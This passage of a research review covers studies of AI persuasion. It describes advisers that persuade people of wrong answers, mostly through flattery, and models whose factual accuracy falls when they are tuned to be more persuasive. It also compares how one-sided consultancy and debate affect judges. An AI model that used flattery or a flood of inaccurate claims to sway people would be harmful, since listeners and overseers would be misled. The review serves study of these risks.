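This growing suspicion may depend on people knowing enough to catch some of the false advice. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used harder questions about science, logic and probability. In a preliminary test, people answered 47% of them correctly, no better than guessing between the two options.

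Participants answered 30 questions alone and then discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each. On the first four, the researchers controlled whether the adviser always, half the time or never argued for the correct answer. They used the fifth to see how much people still relied on the adviser.

When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted an adviser 67% of the time if it had been right and 21% of the time if it had been wrong. When they didn't learn the answers, a consistently wrong adviser persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for a consistently right one.

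Jones and colleagues also found little evidence that true answers were easier to argue for. True answers had an advantage only when people were already very confident, presumably because those people could recognise a bad argument. Flattery was the strategy most closely associated with success, and it gives a listener no information about the answer. In another experiment, people trusted AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time.

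### More persuasive political arguments, fewer accurate claims

Most political opinions can't be scored as correct or incorrect, so Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues examined whether the models' factual claims were true. This differs from judge accuracy, because a person can adopt a reasonable opinion after hearing false claims, or a poor one after hearing true but selective claims.

The researchers collected 466,769 factual claims from the conversations, and a model with web search rated each from 0 to 100 for accuracy. On a sample of claims, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. The researchers counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate, and 81% of the claims met that threshold.

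Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence was the most effective of the eight strategies tested. It raised agreement by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. But with the facts-and-evidence strategy, 62% of the claims made by the newer version of GPT-4o were accurate, down from 78% without it. GPT-4.5's accuracy also fell, by 10 points in one experiment and 14 in another.

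The researchers also tried to make the models themselves more persuasive. They used best-of-N sampling, in which a scoring model predicted how much each of at least 12 possible replies would change the listener's mind. They also trained models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations.

| Change | Effect on persuasion, in percentage points | Effect on the share of accurate claims, in percentage points |
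|---|---|---|
| Choosing the most persuasive reply (Llama models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations (Llama models) | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |
| Using the newer GPT-4o instead of the older one | +3.5 | −12.5 |

Among models that researchers fine-tuned in the same way, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. But accuracy fell when researchers made a particular model more persuasive, or when a developer's new version of a model was more persuasive. Comparing models that differ mainly in size could therefore suggest that persuasiveness and accuracy rise together, even if training any one of those models to persuade would make its claims less accurate.

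The falsehoods may be a side effect of making more claims. The most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training produced about 22 factual claims per conversation, compared with an average of 5.6, and the share of inaccurate claims rose from 16% to 30%. A typical conversation therefore contained more than three times as many accurate claims but about seven times as many inaccurate ones.

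To test whether the falsehoods themselves persuade people, the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to make up information. The share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, and persuasion did not increase significantly. This supports the idea that the falsehoods are a side effect rather than a cause of persuasion, but the test is weak because inaccuracy rose so little.

The later comparison with expert debaters found a similar pattern. Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Thirteen groups are too few to conclude much from that difference, but listeners clearly had trouble spotting falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was barely correlated (0.05) with whether listeners thought the persuader had lied or made things up.

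### Why persuasion helps some judges and misleads other listeners

These findings are compatible with the experiments in which more persuasive debaters led judges to more correct answers. A debate judge always hears someone defend the true answer. The quiz takers heard only one side, which was wrong about half the time, and listeners in the political conversations heard no reply to the AI's claims.

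The lack of an opponent is probably the most important difference. In Khan and colleagues' consultancies, consultants could use the same verified quotations as debaters, yet judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. Verifying quotations was therefore not enough to protect judges who heard only one side.

Even when debaters face an opponent, higher ratings don't always go with more accurate judging. In the studies by Kenton and colleagues and by Panickssery and colleagues, judge accuracy did not clearly rise with the debaters' ratings on tasks without a hidden text. The strongest positive results come from debates with both an opponent and software that checked quotations.

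Length limits may matter as well. Khan and colleagues allowed each debater at most 450 words over three rounds. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI wrote 294 words per reply, or about 1,900 in a typical conversation, and made about 37 factual claims. When the researchers held it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 claims, and its lead over the best-prepared debaters disappeared. Making many factual claims seems to work best on listeners when no opponent replies. Word limits in debate restrict this method and leave an opponent fewer claims to answer.

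Paying listeners to be right doesn't seem to be enough to protect them from false advice. The quiz takers earned money for correct answers, but Claude's false advice still lowered their accuracy by 15 percentage points. The political conversations had no correct opinion to reward.

Telling people the correct answers worked better, because it taught them to distrust an adviser that had been wrong. However, this requires knowing the answers. When they aren't known, people could first test the AI system on other questions with known answers, but a good record there may lead them to trust it too much elsewhere. In one conversation that Jones and colleagues describe, an AI adviser argued for the correct answer four times and then talked the participant out of a correct answer on the fifth question.
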